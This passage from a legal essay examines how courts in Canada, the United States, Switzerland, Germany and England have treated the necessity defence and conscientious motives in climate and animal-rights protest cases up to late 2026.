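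Lamperson convicted them in 2024. He had no doubt that climate change was an existential threat, but found that they had failed at least two of the three tests from *Perka*, according to CTV News' *Judge rejects 'necessity defence' from B.C. climate activists charged in disruptive protests*. Canadian appeal judges had already stopped two opponents of the Trans Mountain pipeline from raising the defence in 2020, holding that it had "no air of reality", according to Olijnyk's (2020) *B.C. court’s rejection of necessity defence a blow to fighting climate change*.

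The requirement that there be no lawful alternative is a stronger objection to these protesters than the requirement of imminence. Heatwaves already kill people, and greenhouse gases released today will do damage for centuries, so waiting until a particular disaster is about to happen would be as foolish as the hiker waiting until he is too weak to force the door. Courts disagree about how well a lawful alternative has to work. In a different kind of case, an appeal court in British Columbia upheld the contempt conviction of Chief Dsta'hyl, who had defied an injunction protecting a gas pipeline and relied on Wet'suwet'en law. According to JURIST's *British Columbia appeal court upholds contempt conviction of Indigenous rights defender*, the judges held that breaking the injunction was not a last resort, because he could have challenged it in court.

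Courts in Washington State have been more willing to hear evidence that lawful methods were useless. The Rev. George Taylor blocked a coal train in Spokane in 2016 and wanted to tell jurors that he had no reasonable legal alternative. Legal Newsline reports that the trial judge agreed to let him, an appeals court reversed that decision, and the state's supreme court later allowed the argument. According to Sightline, an appeals court in the case of another activist, Ward, held that the trial judge should not have excluded all of Ward's evidence of necessity, and indicated that the jury should decide the question of alternatives. Sightline is a research organisation, and one of its employees was among the experts the trial judge had excluded.

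Even if lawful campaigning has failed, the protester still has to show that his crime would work. According to Vachon and Hamilton's *The Climate Necessity Defense* (2024), the defence in Washington, D.C., and many other places requires the crime to have a direct effect on the threatened harm. Getting indoors warms the alpinist immediately, but a blockade reduces emissions only if it persuades other people to act, and they may react by supporting harsher laws against protesters. If putting pressure on a government were enough, nearly any determined political movement could use the defence.

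The clearest ruling on necessity in 2026 came on 30 April, when a Californian appeal court rejected the defence in an animal rights case against Wayne Hsiung, who is also a defendant in the Ridglan case. According to Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, the judges thought extensive advance planning undermined his claim to have acted in an emergency. Planning is useful evidence that somebody had time to try lawful methods, but it doesn't prove those methods would have worked. Rescuers who plan carefully may also do less damage than those who rush in.

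European courts have mostly decided recent climate cases on other grounds. In February 2026 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *6B_996/2023* (2026) upheld a protester's conviction over the blockade of a bridge in Zurich that stopped trams for about three hours. The main issue was freedom of assembly. The following month, a German court acquitted a road-blocker because the protest had delayed only a few drivers briefly, according to the summary of LG Aschaffenburg's *Nötigung durch sogenannte "Klimakleber"* (2026). Courts can therefore tolerate minor disruption without accepting that the protesters were preventing a disaster.

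*Climate protest and conscientious motivation after R v Hallam* (Ní Chearnaigh, 2026) describes how English courts came to restrict what climate defendants can argue at trial while still considering their motives at sentencing. In 2008 a jury heard expert evidence about the climate and acquitted six people who had damaged a coal-fired power station. Parliament had made it lawful to damage property in the belief that the owner would consent if they knew the circumstances. The Court of Appeal has since held that those circumstances do not include the urgency of climate change. Another court rejected a protester's argument that spray-painting council offices was meant to protect property from climate change, because putting pressure on a council does not itself protect anything immediately.

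After conviction, judges must take conscientious motives into account. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in *Hallam*, a group of sixteen applications from Just Stop Oil protesters. It reduced all five sentences in one of the cases because the trial judge had ignored the protesters' motives. The Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2025. The reduction can be modest. In an earlier case, the Court of Appeal upheld sentences of around three years for two people who hung in hammocks from a motorway bridge for about 36 hours, delaying over half a million vehicles.

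This form of mercy is more open than a royal pardon, because anyone can read the principle and a defendant can appeal if a judge ignores it. It also suits protesters better than a necessity defence would. The senior judge Lord Hoffmann described a convention under which protesters act with a sense of proportion and accept their punishment, while judges take their motives into account. Accepting a penalty need not defeat a protester's aim of changing people's minds, but penalising the driver punishes him for saving a life.

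But judges don't have to reveal how much they have reduced a sentence for conscience, as Ní Chearnaigh points out, so neither the protester nor the public can tell how much difference it made. A political motive can also lead to a longer sentence. In June 2026 a judge sentenced four Palestine Action activists for damage at a factory near Bristol owned by the arms company Elbit Systems. No one had charged them with terrorism, but the judge found a terrorist connection, partly because they had acted for a political cause, and imposed longer sentences. Ní Chearnaigh warns that judges could treat serious property damage by climate protesters in the same way.

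Juries remain hard to predict. On 25 November 2026 a London jury acquitted five Extinction Rebellion activists of conspiring to damage the headquarters of Rupert Murdoch's British newspapers during the 2022 heatwave. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy in “Victory for common sense”* (2026) quotes a defendant who hoped the verdict showed that people were becoming harder to mislead about the climate, but who also said that the prosecution had no evidence of a conspiracy. The jurors may therefore have acquitted without forming any view about an emergency.
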